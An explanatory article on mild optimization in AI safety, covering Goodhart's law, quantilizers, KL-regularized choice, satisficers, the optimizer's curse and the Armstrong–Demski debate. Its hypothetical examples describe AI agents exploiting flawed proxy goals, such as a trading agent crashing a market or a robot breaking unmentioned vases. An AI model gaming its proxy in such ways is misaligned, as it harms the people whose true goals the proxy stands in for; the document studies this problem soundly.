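# Mild optimization: a principled decision rule, or a stopgap for unmodeled uncertainty?

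## Proxy goals, maximizers and mild optimizers

Mild optimization, or soft optimization, is any way of choosing that deliberately stops short of the option that scores highest on the chooser's stated goal. It is discussed mainly in AI safety research. Designers have to give a machine a goal it can compute, and that goal seldom captures everything they want. A machine that maximizes the goal may therefore choose an option that scores extremely well but that nobody would have approved. A mild optimizer instead settles for an option that scores well. Some researchers consider this a sound decision rule in its own right, while others consider it a stopgap because they think an agent that understood how far to trust its goal would have no reason to hold back.

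### True and proxy utility

True utility, V, is how good an outcome is by the standards of the people the agent serves. Proxy utility, U, is the measurable stand-in that the agent works with, whether its designers wrote it down or it learned it from data. Such pairs are common outside computing. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* mentions education and test scores, health and step counts, welfare and GDP, and good research and citation counts. Each measure is related to the value but leaves some of it out.

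The same pair appears in work on language models. One common way to improve a model's answers is best-of-N selection: generate N answers to a prompt, score each with an automatic scorer, and return the top one. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyzes this method mathematically, assigning every answer both a true utility and a proxy score. As N grows, the winning answer's expected proxy score never falls, but its expected true utility may start to fall at some point, and the paper studies whether, where and how fast that happens.

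A maximizer is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected value by its own reckoning. For an option a with possible outcomes o, expected utility is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

that is, each outcome's utility weighted by how probable the agent thinks the outcome is if it takes a. The probabilities are the agent's own. Before it looks at a piece of evidence it has a prior, a starting distribution over hypotheses. Afterwards it has a posterior, which Bayes' rule supplies: the probability of hypothesis h given evidence e is P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e). Suppose an agent starts out 10% confident that its scoring software is faulty, and thinks that faulty software produces an absurdly high score half the time and sound software one time in twenty. On seeing such a score it should move to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%.

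An expected utility maximizer can use either U or V as its utility. An agent that maximizes U treats the proxy as its goal, while an agent that maximizes V treats the proxy scores as evidence about a goal it cannot observe directly and maximizes the posterior expectation of V given those scores. People who disagree about mild optimization often have different maximizers in mind.

### Goodhart's law

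Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true goal once someone optimizes the proxy. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that share the name.

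In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true goal plus random noise: U = V + X. Choosing the option with the highest U selects for a high V and also for a lucky X, so the winner's true utility predictably falls short of its score. *New paper* (2018), a summary of the taxonomy by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the example of basketball. Height helps, but the best player is 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure has this effect. It is also the mildest of the mechanisms, because in their simple model a higher cut-off on U still brings a higher V on average, though the gain is smaller than the scores suggest. This holds as long as every option's noise is of the same kind.

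Extremal Goodhart is more serious. The relation between proxy and goal holds in the ordinary range where people observed it but fails at the extremes to which optimization leads. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit is a good guide to damage on most days but not in a hurricane. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the failure to two causes. The model behind the proxy may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve that bends only outside the range of the data. Or a different process may take over at the extremes, so that a model that was correct in the ordinary range no longer applies.

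In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with goals of their own act on the proxy. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, whereupon people bred cobras to kill, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. (Manheim and Garrabrant also describe causal Goodhart, in which an intervention raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher simply alters the grades.)

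According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the theoretical problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, these mechanisms tend to appear roughly in order as optimization grows more powerful: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Tests on a weak system may therefore miss the adversarial form. Outside adversaries have reason to wait until the test is over, and adversaries that arise from the system's own optimization will not appear until that optimization is strong enough. This ordering also gives the simplest reason for mild optimization. If the worst failures come with the strongest optimization, an agent may do well to avoid optimizing that hard.

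### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "mild optimization" goes back at least to March 2016. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, listed it, also under the name "soft optimization", among the problems for a general-purpose AI that carries out limited jobs for its users. Such a system, asked to paint one car pink, should do so and stop, rather than fill the galaxies with pink cars. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry on an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, distinguishes mildness from low impact. Mildness is how hard the system pushes on its goal, whatever that goal is. A system told to keep its side effects small could still push so hard to reduce them to zero that it might break a subtly flawed measure of side effects.

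Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, then made mild optimization one of eight research topics in an agenda for MIRI. They asked how to design systems that pursue their goals "without trying too hard". They remarked that many AI systems of the day were mild only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder, and that nobody could rely on this as the systems improved. By 2020 the link with Goodhart's law had become part of the definition. On the forum LessWrong, plex and TurnTrout (2020) describe mild optimization as an approach for mitigating Goodhart's law.

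### Three mild rules

The quantilizer and KL-regularized choice both start from a base distribution, a probability distribution over options that people consider ordinary and fairly safe. A natural candidate is the probability that a person would take each action.

A quantilizer ranks the options by expected utility, takes the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from that fraction. Each option a in that fraction has probability base(a)/q, and every other option has probability zero. With q = 1 the agent copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximizer. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, introduced the rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop, whose abstract appears in MIRI's announcement, *New paper*. Her motivating case is an agent told to win money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. Suppose,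 with invented numbers, that the base distribution gives a market-crashing scheme a probability of 1 in 10,000 and that this scheme earns the most. A maximizer picks it every time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it one time in a hundred. A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution, and Taylor's guarantee about the rule's expected harm depends on that limit.

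Whether the rule works depends on its base distribution. Taylor and colleagues call this the main problem, since a random draw from the whole distribution has to be safe and a random draw from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job.

KL-regularized choice replaces the cut-off with a price. The agent picks the choice probabilities p that maximize

Σ p(a) · U(a) − β · KL(p ‖ base),

where KL(p ‖ base) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/base(a)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from the base distribution, and β is the price of moving. Setting the derivative for each p(a) to zero, while the probabilities still sum to one, gives the solution

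p(a) ∝ base(a) · exp(U(a)/β).

A large β keeps the agent close to the base distribution, and a β near zero makes it maximize over the options the base distribution allows. The penalty applies to the average departure from the base distribution, so it doesn't cap how much more likely any single option can become. If the market-crashing scheme outscores every other option by 10β, the factor exp(10), about 22,000, outweighs its base probability of 1 in 10,000, and the agent picks it about 69% of the time.

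How well such a rule does depends on where the proxy's errors lie. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small example with an entropy-regularized rule of this family, starting from a base distribution with a true reward of 0.3085. With a proxy that overrates outputs that are rare under the base distribution, true reward rises to about 0.666 at first, then drops to 0.398 as optimization continues. With a proxy whose biggest error is on an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start, so no mild setting improves on the base distribution.

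The satisficer needs no base distribution. It accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, an idea that goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon in 1956 and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom later suggested for AI. Satisficing differs from capping the utility function, as Arbital's entry points out. An agent that maximizes a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise will still prefer a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, and it will keep using resources to raise its chances. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 may stop at either, but it doesn't have to choose a modest plan. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that strategy would pass. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw.

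### A thousand plans

In an invented example that illustrates the disagreement, an agent must carry out one of 1,000 plans. The base distribution is uniform, so each plan has probability 1/1,000. The plans' true utilities come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent sees only a proxy score for each plan, which is the plan's true utility plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0. For 999 ordinary plans, the error has a standard deviation of 1, so their scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, and the best of them scores about 4.6. The remaining plan is exotic, and its error has a standard deviation of 10. It scores 30, roughly three standard deviations above average for a plan of that kind.

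An agent that maximizes the score takes the exotic plan. What a better agent would do depends on what it believes about the errors in the scores. It may know that the exotic plan's error is ten times as spread out as the others. It may believe that all 1,000 errors have a standard deviation of 1, or assign some probability to each possibility. It may also be unaware that scores can be wrong in this way. Which of these agents has a reason to choose mildly, and would it still have that reason once its beliefs were corrected?

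### What "principled" can mean

Defenders and critics of mild optimization disagree about whether it is principled, but they do not always mean the same thing by the word. In one sense, a rule is principled if no other rule does better, given what the chooser knows and what counts as success. MIRI reports a claim of this type for quantilizers, that quantilization is optimal among strategies that respect the same limit on cost. Such a result is useful only to the extent that it accurately describes what the chooser knows.

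Another is coherence, as judged by axioms about choice. Decision theorists lay down conditions on preferences, for instance that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and then prove that a person who meets all of them acts as if following a certain rule. The best-known set, from the statistician Leonard Savage, leads to expected-utility maximization. Rostek's *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010) works in Savage's setting and derives from axioms a different rule, which judges an action by a chosen quantile of its possible results, such as the median, instead of the average. This rule is not a quantilizer, since it uses no base distribution and picks the action that scores best on the chosen quantile. But it shows that departing from expected utility is not automatically incoherent. That depends on which axioms the departure breaks and whether they should be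 accepted.

The remaining property is endorsement on reflection, or reflective stability. A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent using it would keep it when able to rewrite itself or build successors. Arbital's entry contrasts this with the weaker property of reflective consistency. A satisficer is reflectively consistent because it would accept building another satisficer, but it is not reflectively stable because it may accept building a maximizer just as readily.

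### The agent and the designer

Whether a limit on optimization makes sense depends on whose goal we judge it by. Game programmers often limit how far a chess program searches so that people enjoy playing it. Taylor and colleagues treat the limit as a response to a goal that is hard to write down, namely to challenge the human player but not too much. The programmer has an excellent reason to build in the limit. But the program's actual goal is to win, which gives it no reason to choose the limit, because a deeper search would serve that goal better.

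MIRI's agenda addresses a designer's problem, which is how to build systems that do not try too hard. A designer often knows things that the agent does not, such as that the goal was a rough draft or that testing covered only ordinary cases. In the 1,000-plan example, the designer may suspect that a few plans have very unreliable scores without being able to say which ones. If the designer can give the agent that suspicion as a belief, there may be no need to build in mildness. But if the designer cannot express the suspicion as a probability distribution, mildness may be the best thing to build, even though the agent would see no point in it given its own beliefs.

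## The stopgap view: an agent with the right beliefs would maximize

Suppose the designer in the 1,000-plan example manages to express the suspicion about unreliable scores as a probability distribution and gives it to the agent. People who regard mild optimization as a stopgap think the agent should then maximize expected true utility, and that holding back would only lose value. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong defended this position in a series of posts between 2018 and 2021. Its mathematical core is older and comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options with uncertain results.

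### Why the top score disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value and takes that estimate at face value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. In the paper's illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three alternatives are all worth exactly 0, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets 0.

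The general proof is short. Let U(a) = V(a) + X(a), where X(a) is the error in the score of action a, and assume that the error averages zero whatever the true utility is. For an action named in advance, the score is then right on average. Now hold the true utilities fixed at some values v. Let A* be the action with the highest score and â the action that is truly best. Averaging over the errors,

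E[U(A*)] ≥ E[U(â)] = v(â) ≥ E[v(A*)].

The first inequality holds because A* is defined as the action with the highest score. The equality holds because â does not depend on the errors, so its score is right on average, and the last inequality holds because no action is truly better than â. The average score of A* therefore exceeds its average true utility, unless A* is always the truly best action. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and the derivation applies to any unbiased score.

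### Ranking by expected true utility

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods before choosing, an attitude they describe as disciplined skepticism. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blogger recalls publishing an overlapping paper a year after theirs that also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

The adjustment works as follows. The agent starts with a joint probability distribution over true utilities and scores. Once it has seen all the scores, u, it works out for every action the expected true utility given those scores:

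f(u, a) = E[V(a) | U = u].

It then takes the action B(u) for which f is highest. Since this is also a selection of the highest number from a list, one might expect the winner to disappoint again. It doesn't. Take any rule d that picks an action on the strength of the scores. Averaging over all the scores that might come up,

E[f(U, d(U))] = E[ E[V(d(U)) | U] ] = E[V(d(U))].

Once the agent knows the scores, d(u) is a fixed action, and f(u, d(u)) is by definition its expected true utility. This gives the first equality. The second holds because the average of conditional averages is the overall average. The result applies to every rule d, including B. The forecast for the chosen action is unbiased because it is conditioned on everything that went into the choice.

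B also does at least as well as any other rule. For every set of scores u, f(u, B(u)) is at least as large as f(u, a) for each action a, and so at least as large as any weighted average of these values. A quantilizer or KL-regularized choice that uses the same scores has such a weighted average as its expected value. The action B chooses may still turn out badly, but the agent could not have predicted this from what it knew.

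The adjustment often changes the forecast but not the choice. Suppose that three options have true utilities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their scores have errors of the same size. Expected true utility is then half the score. The highest score averages about 1.2, and the agent both forecasts and gets 0.6 on average, but it should still take the option with the highest score. The choice can change when some scores are less reliable than others. A comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* points to a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on this case. If reliability varies enough between options, taking the top scorer is predictably the wrong choice.

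### The thousand plans, with correct beliefs

In the 1,000-plan example, reliability does vary. If true utility is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is normal with standard deviation σ, then

E[V | u] = u / (1 + σ²).

For an ordinary plan σ = 1, so the best ordinary score of 4.6 is worth about 2.3. For the exotic plan σ = 10, so its score of 30 is worth 30/101, or about 0.3. The agent therefore takes the ordinary plan. To match it, the exotic plan would have to score about 232, which is 23 standard deviations above the average for its kind.

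The agent can make the same choice without knowing which plan is exotic, as long as it shares the designer's vague worry that a few plans have nearly worthless scores. Suppose it believes only that each plan, independently, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exotic. A score of 30 is 21 standard deviations out for an ordinary plan and 3 for an exotic one, so the agent becomes practically certain that the plan with this score is exotic and again values it at 0.3. It also gives the best ordinary plan a 2.5% chance of being exotic, which lowers that plan's value to about 2.2, but it still takes the ordinary plan.

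An agent with correct beliefs gets less value from a mild rule than from maximizing. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks plans by raw score samples from ten plans, one of them exotic, and gets about 1.7 on average. Maximizing the raw score gets 0.3, so quantilizing is a large improvement in that case. If the quantilizer ranks plans by expected true utility instead, the exotic plan drops out, but the quantilizer still spreads its choice over ten plans and gets about 1.9, which is less than maximizing expected true utility would get.

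Someone also has to choose q. Armstrong argued in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* (2020) that there is no principled way to do so. In one of his sketches, true utility drops sharply once q falls below a critical value. In another, q can go far lower before problems start, and the designer doesn't know which sketch is accurate. In the 1,000-plan example, a quantilizer that ranks by raw score does best with q around 0.008. At 0.001 it always picks the exotic plan, and at 0.1 it selects from too many mediocre plans. The best q would change if there were more exotic plans, or wilder ones. To find it, the designer has to know how the errors behave, and an agent with that knowledge could maximize expected true utility instead and get 2.3.

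### When expected value falls as the score rises

For the agent that gives every plan a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exotic, a plan's expected true utility rises with its score to a peak of about 2.4 at a score of 5. It then falls to about 0.2 at a score of 7, because a plan that scores this high is far more likely to be exotic.

How common this is depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how quickly extreme values become rare. Suppose both distributions are bell-shaped, with densities that fall off like exp(−|x|^β), up to scaling. The normal distribution has β = 2, and a smaller β gives heavier tails. For most combinations of tails, expected true utility keeps growing without limit as the score rises. It stops growing only when the errors have heavier tails than the true utilities and a β of 1 or less. With thin-tailed errors, the most likely way to get a huge score is for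 true utility and error both to be large. With heavy-tailed errors, a single enormous error is a far more likely cause, so the score contains little information about the true utility.

Errors can also have heavy tails because their size varies from action to action. Suppose that each action's error is normal, but its standard deviation is drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of about 3.3. Expected true utility is then highest for actions with modest scores, and at very high scores it falls back towards 0, the average over all actions. This holds whether true utility is normal with standard deviation 1 or uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. If errors come from several sources with different averages, expected true utility can rise and fall several times as scores increase, so middling scores can be as misleading as extreme ones.

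An agent with the right distribution computes this curve and takes the option at its peak. It is maximizing by its own estimates, so it needs no separate instruction to hold back. It would look mild to an observer who saw only the scores, because it passes over options with far higher scores.

### A robot between two squares

The calculations so far concern errors in a score, but a designer may also be unsure which goal is right. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot that starts between two squares, left and right, and can move one square per turn or stay put. One candidate reward function gives 1 for every turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for every turn on the right. The robot has 50.1% credence in the first, 49.9% in the second, and no way to find out more. The policy with the highest expected reward is to go left and stay there forever.

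Staying on one square earns the robot 0.501 per turn, while moving back and forth would earn about 0.25 because the robot would spend half its turns in the middle. Many people would still call staying a Goodhart failure, since a difference of 0.2 percentage points makes the right square count for nothing. Armstrong also considers someone who cares only about the right square and knows beforehand that their reward function is as likely to come out slightly ahead as slightly behind. That person would tell the robot to maximize whichever function turned out more probable, and would object only after learning that theirs was the less probable one.

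Armstrong concludes that the robot behaves perfectly well given its beliefs. If its behavior still seems wrong, that is because its beliefs leave out things we know about our own goals. One is that returns diminish. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1), which is about 0.3 after ten turns. If the robot also discounts later rewards, however slightly, its best policy for any nonzero credences is to keep returning to both squares. Human values seem to be like this. In Armstrong's example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both.

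Another problem is that simple proxies tend to get too much credence. The true goal is probably complicated, so a learning process that favors simple hypotheses will underrate it. That breaks the symmetry that the advance agreement relied on, and Armstrong thinks this problem is probably the most important one to solve. Some candidate goals may also be much easier to satisfy than others, and a maximizer would then put its effort into the easy ones. Rescaling the reward functions to a comparable range fixes this, but every known method introduces small distortions.

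The result also depends on whether compromise is possible. If we add a square that yields 0.7 under the first reward function and 0.5 under the second, its expected reward is about 0.60, so the robot goes there and both goals do fairly well. If that square instead yields 1.5 under the first and −0.1 under the second, its expected reward is about 0.70, so the robot goes there and harms the second goal. Even then, someone who cared only about the second goal would have agreed to the policy beforehand.

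Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment that all this assumes a robot unable to learn. If it could gather evidence about the right reward function, doing so would almost always be better than settling on its current best guess. A defender of the stopgap view can accept this, because a maximizer with correct beliefs will gather evidence whenever doing so increases expected value.

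### Telling the agent what the designer knows

Armstrong had given a more practical version of the idea earlier that year in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019). In his example, a robot crosses a grid towards a flag and loses 1 point for every turn it takes. Its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby. The robot steers around the baby but runs over some vases, which the designers also valued but had forgotten to mention. If they added a penalty for vases, the same problem would arise with the next thing they forgot.

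Armstrong suggests treating the baby as an example of the things that matter. From a few labeled examples, the robot can learn that people value about one object in six, each about a tenth as much as a baby. Its best route then takes nine turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected reward of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

People are also overconfident about what they have left out. Suppose that the designers really value one object in three. They first say one in twelve, then correct this to one in nine after the robot has broken too many things. After several reminders that they keep guessing low, they move to one in six and stop. A robot that treats this history as evidence can carry on to one in three by itself, and it will then risk crossing only a single object. Armstrong contrasted AIs with employees. An employee who gets a complicated goal has more room to misbehave, whereas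 an AI's goal is what it actually pursues, so the designers can build their uncertainty into it. If they account for all of it, he wrote, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". He was less sure that they always could, since they may have doubts that nobody has put into words.

Even a single piece of knowledge can change what an agent does, as Armstrong showed in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019). Write V = U + W, where W is the unknown gap between true utility and the proxy. If the agent considers every possible gap exactly as probable as its mirror image, the gaps cancel on average and the agent maximizes the proxy. (This does not conflict with the 1,000-plan calculation. There the errors average zero for a given true utility, so a high score suggests a lucky error. Here the agent believes that the gap averages zero for a given score, which amounts to trusting high scores.)

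But designers usually know that the gap is not symmetric. In Armstrong's example, the true goal is to produce nails and the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. The mirror image of the true goal is twice the pieces of metal minus the nails, and nobody would want that. Suppose the agent learns only that some default policy π₀ is truly better than the policy π* that maximizes the proxy. It follows that

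W(π₀) − W(π*) > U(π*) − U(π₀) ≥ 0,

which rules out more than half of the possible gaps. The remaining ones no longer average zero, so the agent no longer simply maximizes the proxy. A commenter objected that it might just find some very different policy with nearly as high a proxy score, about which it had learned nothing. Armstrong agreed that one bit of information can't do much work. His answer to this is to keep adding what the designers know.

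### Fragile values

Many AI safety researchers believe human values are fragile, meaning that an outcome can lose nearly all its worth if a single important feature is missing. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, the earliest of these posts by Armstrong, builds this belief into an agent's goal. The agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. People care about 5 variables that the agent knows of, and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which. If it maximizes the average of the 5 known variables, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If it maximizes the expected average of all 105, it spends something on the unknown ones too, but almost nothing on a few "stiff" variables that take 40 times as much to raise.

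Armstrong then changes the goal to the lowest value among whichever of the 105 variables people care about, so neglecting any one of them can lower the agent's utility. The agent still maximizes expected utility. When there are few stiff variables, it gambles that people don't care about any of them. With 40, there is about a 99% chance that people care about at least one, so the agent raises nearly all the variables together. Only the goal has changed, so the caution comes from the goal. A commenter objected that this doesn't cover cases in which optimization changes how the variables relate to one another. Armstrong replied that an agent would also become more cautious if it expected such changes and counted them in its utility.

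Fragility also bears on an objection from Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*. He had once claimed that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, and the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* had made the same claim about this type of failure in general. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), partly because an agent maximizing a weighted mixture of possible utility functions may sacrifice the true one completely. Without further assumptions, only a weight above one half guarantees the true function any consideration. An agent that gives equal weight to paperclips and staples may find that objects serving as both are inefficient, and so make only whichever takes fewer resources. Armstrong replied that this happens only if value grows roughly in proportion to resources. If the true utility function falls steeply when something essential is lost,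 the mixture falls steeply too, and the agent avoids the loss. Demski agreed that some extra assumption is necessary but was not sure it should be about resources.

### Why not simply be cautious?

Armstrong gave the most general form of the argument in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). Suppose someone proposes a cautious rule that departs from expected value, such as judging every option by its lowest score under any candidate utility function. They must have a reason to think the rule will do better. If they can state that reason, they can put the information into the probabilities or the utilities. An agent that maximizes expected value can then weigh the danger against everything else at stake, which the cautious rule doesn't allow.

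His example has a trillion trillion variables. Exactly one is essential, but nobody knows which. The minimum rule treats all of them as essential. If one is already below its safe level, an agent following the rule will give up almost any amount of other value for an infinitesimal chance of restoring it. An agent that weighs the possibilities knows that this variable is almost certainly not the essential one, so it sensibly keeps the other value.

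Armstrong also thinks the beliefs need to be right only in some respects. Getting the number of essential variables wrong changes part of the utility function by a constant factor, which usually does little damage. Leaving out a variable altogether, or treating an essential one as merely useful, can be disastrous. He describes the argument as "not fully proven" and concedes that people may be so bad at writing down their values that a crude minimum would be safer in practice.

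### What the argument takes for granted

The argument depends on the agent having the right kind of beliefs. Demski accepts its conclusion in two situations, when the true utility function is actually drawn from the distribution the agent uses, and when that distribution is exactly the agent's own uncertainty, so that no other choice could look better to it. A distribution that engineers write into a machine may fit neither description. The derivation above used a single distribution both to compute f and to average over what might happen. If the distributions used for these two steps differ, f becomes a proxy too, and maximizing it selects for its errors. In the 1,000-plan example, an agent that wrongly believed all errors had a standard deviation of 1 would value the exotic plan at 15 and take it.

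The argument also requires the agent to compute f exactly. This takes one division per plan when the distributions are normal, but it may be far beyond any real machine when the agent has a rich set of hypotheses about what people value. A machine that approximates f is maximizing the approximation.

Finally, expected value has to be the right standard for judging a choice. The agent must have one probability distribution that it trusts, and the designer must want the best result on average. The proof that B has the highest expected true utility gives no reason to prefer B to a designer who would accept a lower average in exchange for a worst-case guarantee.

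## Possibilities the agent has not conceived of

In the 1,000-plan example, an agent that knew how unreliable the exotic plan's score was valued the plan at 0.3 and passed it over. Suppose instead that the agent knows only that this score is less reliable than the others. It believes the error has a standard deviation of 2, when it is actually 10. By the same formula as before, it values the plan at 30/(1 + 4) = 6. The best ordinary plan is worth 2.3, so the agent takes the exotic one. Suppose also that the exotic plan in fact loses 100.

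The stopgap theorist can answer that the agent did badly because its beliefs were bad. If it had assigned probability p to a loss of 100, it would have valued the plan at 6(1 − p) − 100p, which falls below 2.3 once p exceeds 3.7/106, or about 3.5%. The agent would then have taken the ordinary plan and received 2.3 without any mildness.

The reply is that nobody knew to include the disaster. The designers thought about how far scores scatter around true utilities, and they assumed that true utilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. That assumption gives a true utility of −100 or lower a probability of less than 1 in 10^2000, even though the designers never considered how likely such a disaster was.

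### Mixing imperfect goals

Demski's doubts in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* begin with an intuition that he calls loose. If optimizing a somewhat wrong utility function is dangerous, it is unclear why optimizing a weighted average of many such functions should be safe, since the average is also somewhat wrong. The average may be closer to the truth, and so withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski suspects that it would eventually fail about as badly.

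A short proof supports his claim that only a weight above one half protects the true utility function. If every candidate function runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight w, an option that is as bad as possible by the true function has a weighted average of at most 1 − w, and the best option by that function averages at least w. The first option therefore can't win if w is above one half. But if w is 0.4, an option that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others averages 0.6, which beats a compromise that scores 0.55 on every function. The weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one goal against another and doesn't reserve resources for each goal.

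This is a worst case, as Demski grants. The candidates that keep substantial weight have all fitted the same evidence about people, so they should agree on a good deal, but mainly about familiar plans, on which the agent has had feedback. Their scores for unfamiliar plans vary much more, and there are far more unfamiliar plans. An agent searching for the highest average may therefore end up among plans that score extremely high on several candidates and terribly on one. Even if an unfamiliar plan scored high on every candidate, Demski would trust the scores less, because nobody has checked the candidates on such plans.

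### Realizability

A more basic problem for the 1,000-plan agent is that the truth is not among its hypotheses. Many of the guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on realizability, the assumption that the true state of affairs is among the hypotheses an agent considers. Demski thinks this assumption is unrealistic for any agent that is a small part of the world it reasons about, because the world is more complicated than any distribution the agent can write down.

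An agent can become very confident in something false when the true hypothesis is not among those it considers. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one third of the time and that it lands heads two thirds of the time, and the coin is in fact fair. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, so the odds will be around 2^100 to 1 for one of the hypotheses. With more tosses, the odds will eventually swing to favor the other hypothesis, and they will keep swinging back and forth however much evidence the agent gets.

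Demski would like a guarantee of calibration that doesn't depend on realizability. He calls an agent calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by systematically correcting them up or down. If the options that an agent values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner lowers its estimates for them, and may then prefer options that it values at 0.989. This would deal with much of regressional Goodhart, but only after enough experience. An agent that has found its estimates accurate for hundreds of ordinary plans has not learned whether its estimate for an exotic plan is accurate.

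### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong agreed in the comments that his approach needs realizability, and he thought he could achieve it for goals. He defines the correct utility function as whatever a certain process produces when it observes people, given fixed assumptions about how behavior reveals values. The set of candidates has to be enormous, but it includes the correct function by definition. Demski answered that in practice one may have to do without such a large set, and that people don't exactly have a utility function. He still expected a theory without realizability to be more robust.

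Even if Armstrong is right about goals, his definition doesn't cover ignorance of facts. An agent may know exactly how much people dislike poisoned rivers but not know that the exotic plan will poison one.

Armstrong's second reply bears on this gap. An agent needn't foresee every problem, he argued, as long as it will see the problem as a problem when it meets one. That is a much weaker demand, and for many errors it seems sufficient. A robot that has never thought about vases can stop after the first one if it recognizes the breakage as bad. It does not help when the first instance does most of the damage, as with a single choice that loses 100. (His third reply, that the half-weight result fails when values are fragile, is the one described in the previous section.)

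Another commenter proposed that the agent look for the missing hypothesis before acting. For example, you might be caring for a pet alien that can tell you only a little about what it likes, and have an unusual idea that would make it extremely happy if your current hypotheses are right. You could look for a new hypothesis that fits everything you have seen but implies that the idea would kill the alien. If you find one, you ask before going ahead. The commenter added that the agent doesn't need the true utility function among its candidates, as long as some candidate would veto whatever the true one would veto.

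This is good advice, and a maximizer could follow it. Demski replied that asking has downsides, so the agent will eventually stop asking and optimize whatever mixture remains. The advice also works only if the search for new hypotheses succeeds. The commenter thought that an agent that fails to find the fatal hypothesis probably isn't very clever, but that doesn't help people who have to build agents of limited cleverness.

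### Beliefs about beliefs

A real agent has to estimate f, the expected true utility given the scores, from a guessed prior. Maximizing that estimate favors options whose utility it overestimates, so Goodhart's law applies to the agent's beliefs too.

We could give the agent beliefs about how its prior might be wrong, but those beliefs would be estimates too. *Cautiousness* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2012) describes Tom, who has arrived at his best probabilities for an unfamiliar choice and is still nervous. He could put a prior over possible priors, and another prior over that, but he has no reason to be more confident in the higher levels than in the first, and will probably be less confident. He has to stop somewhere, and when he does he still won't think he has captured all his uncertainty.

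Compte and Postlewaite consider someone estimating a quantity, such as the number of coins in a jar. The optimal report moves the raw estimate towards the average for such quantities, which the model assumes the person knows. If the average is itself uncertain, the modeler can add a noisy signal of it, but the optimal report then depends on the variance of that signal and several other numbers, all of which the person has to know exactly. Assuming that people know the average also leads to an odd prediction. If they have less time to look at the jar, their estimates become noisier, but their reports move closer together because everyone relies more on the same average. Compte and Postlewaite regard this as an artifact of the assumption.

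A Bayesian can reply that the extra levels are unnecessary. If an agent gives weights w₁, w₂, … to the distributions p₁, p₂, …, its expected utilities are the same as under the single distribution Σ wᵢpᵢ. Beliefs about beliefs therefore either change the agent's ordinary beliefs, in which case it hadn't finished forming them, or don't affect what it does.

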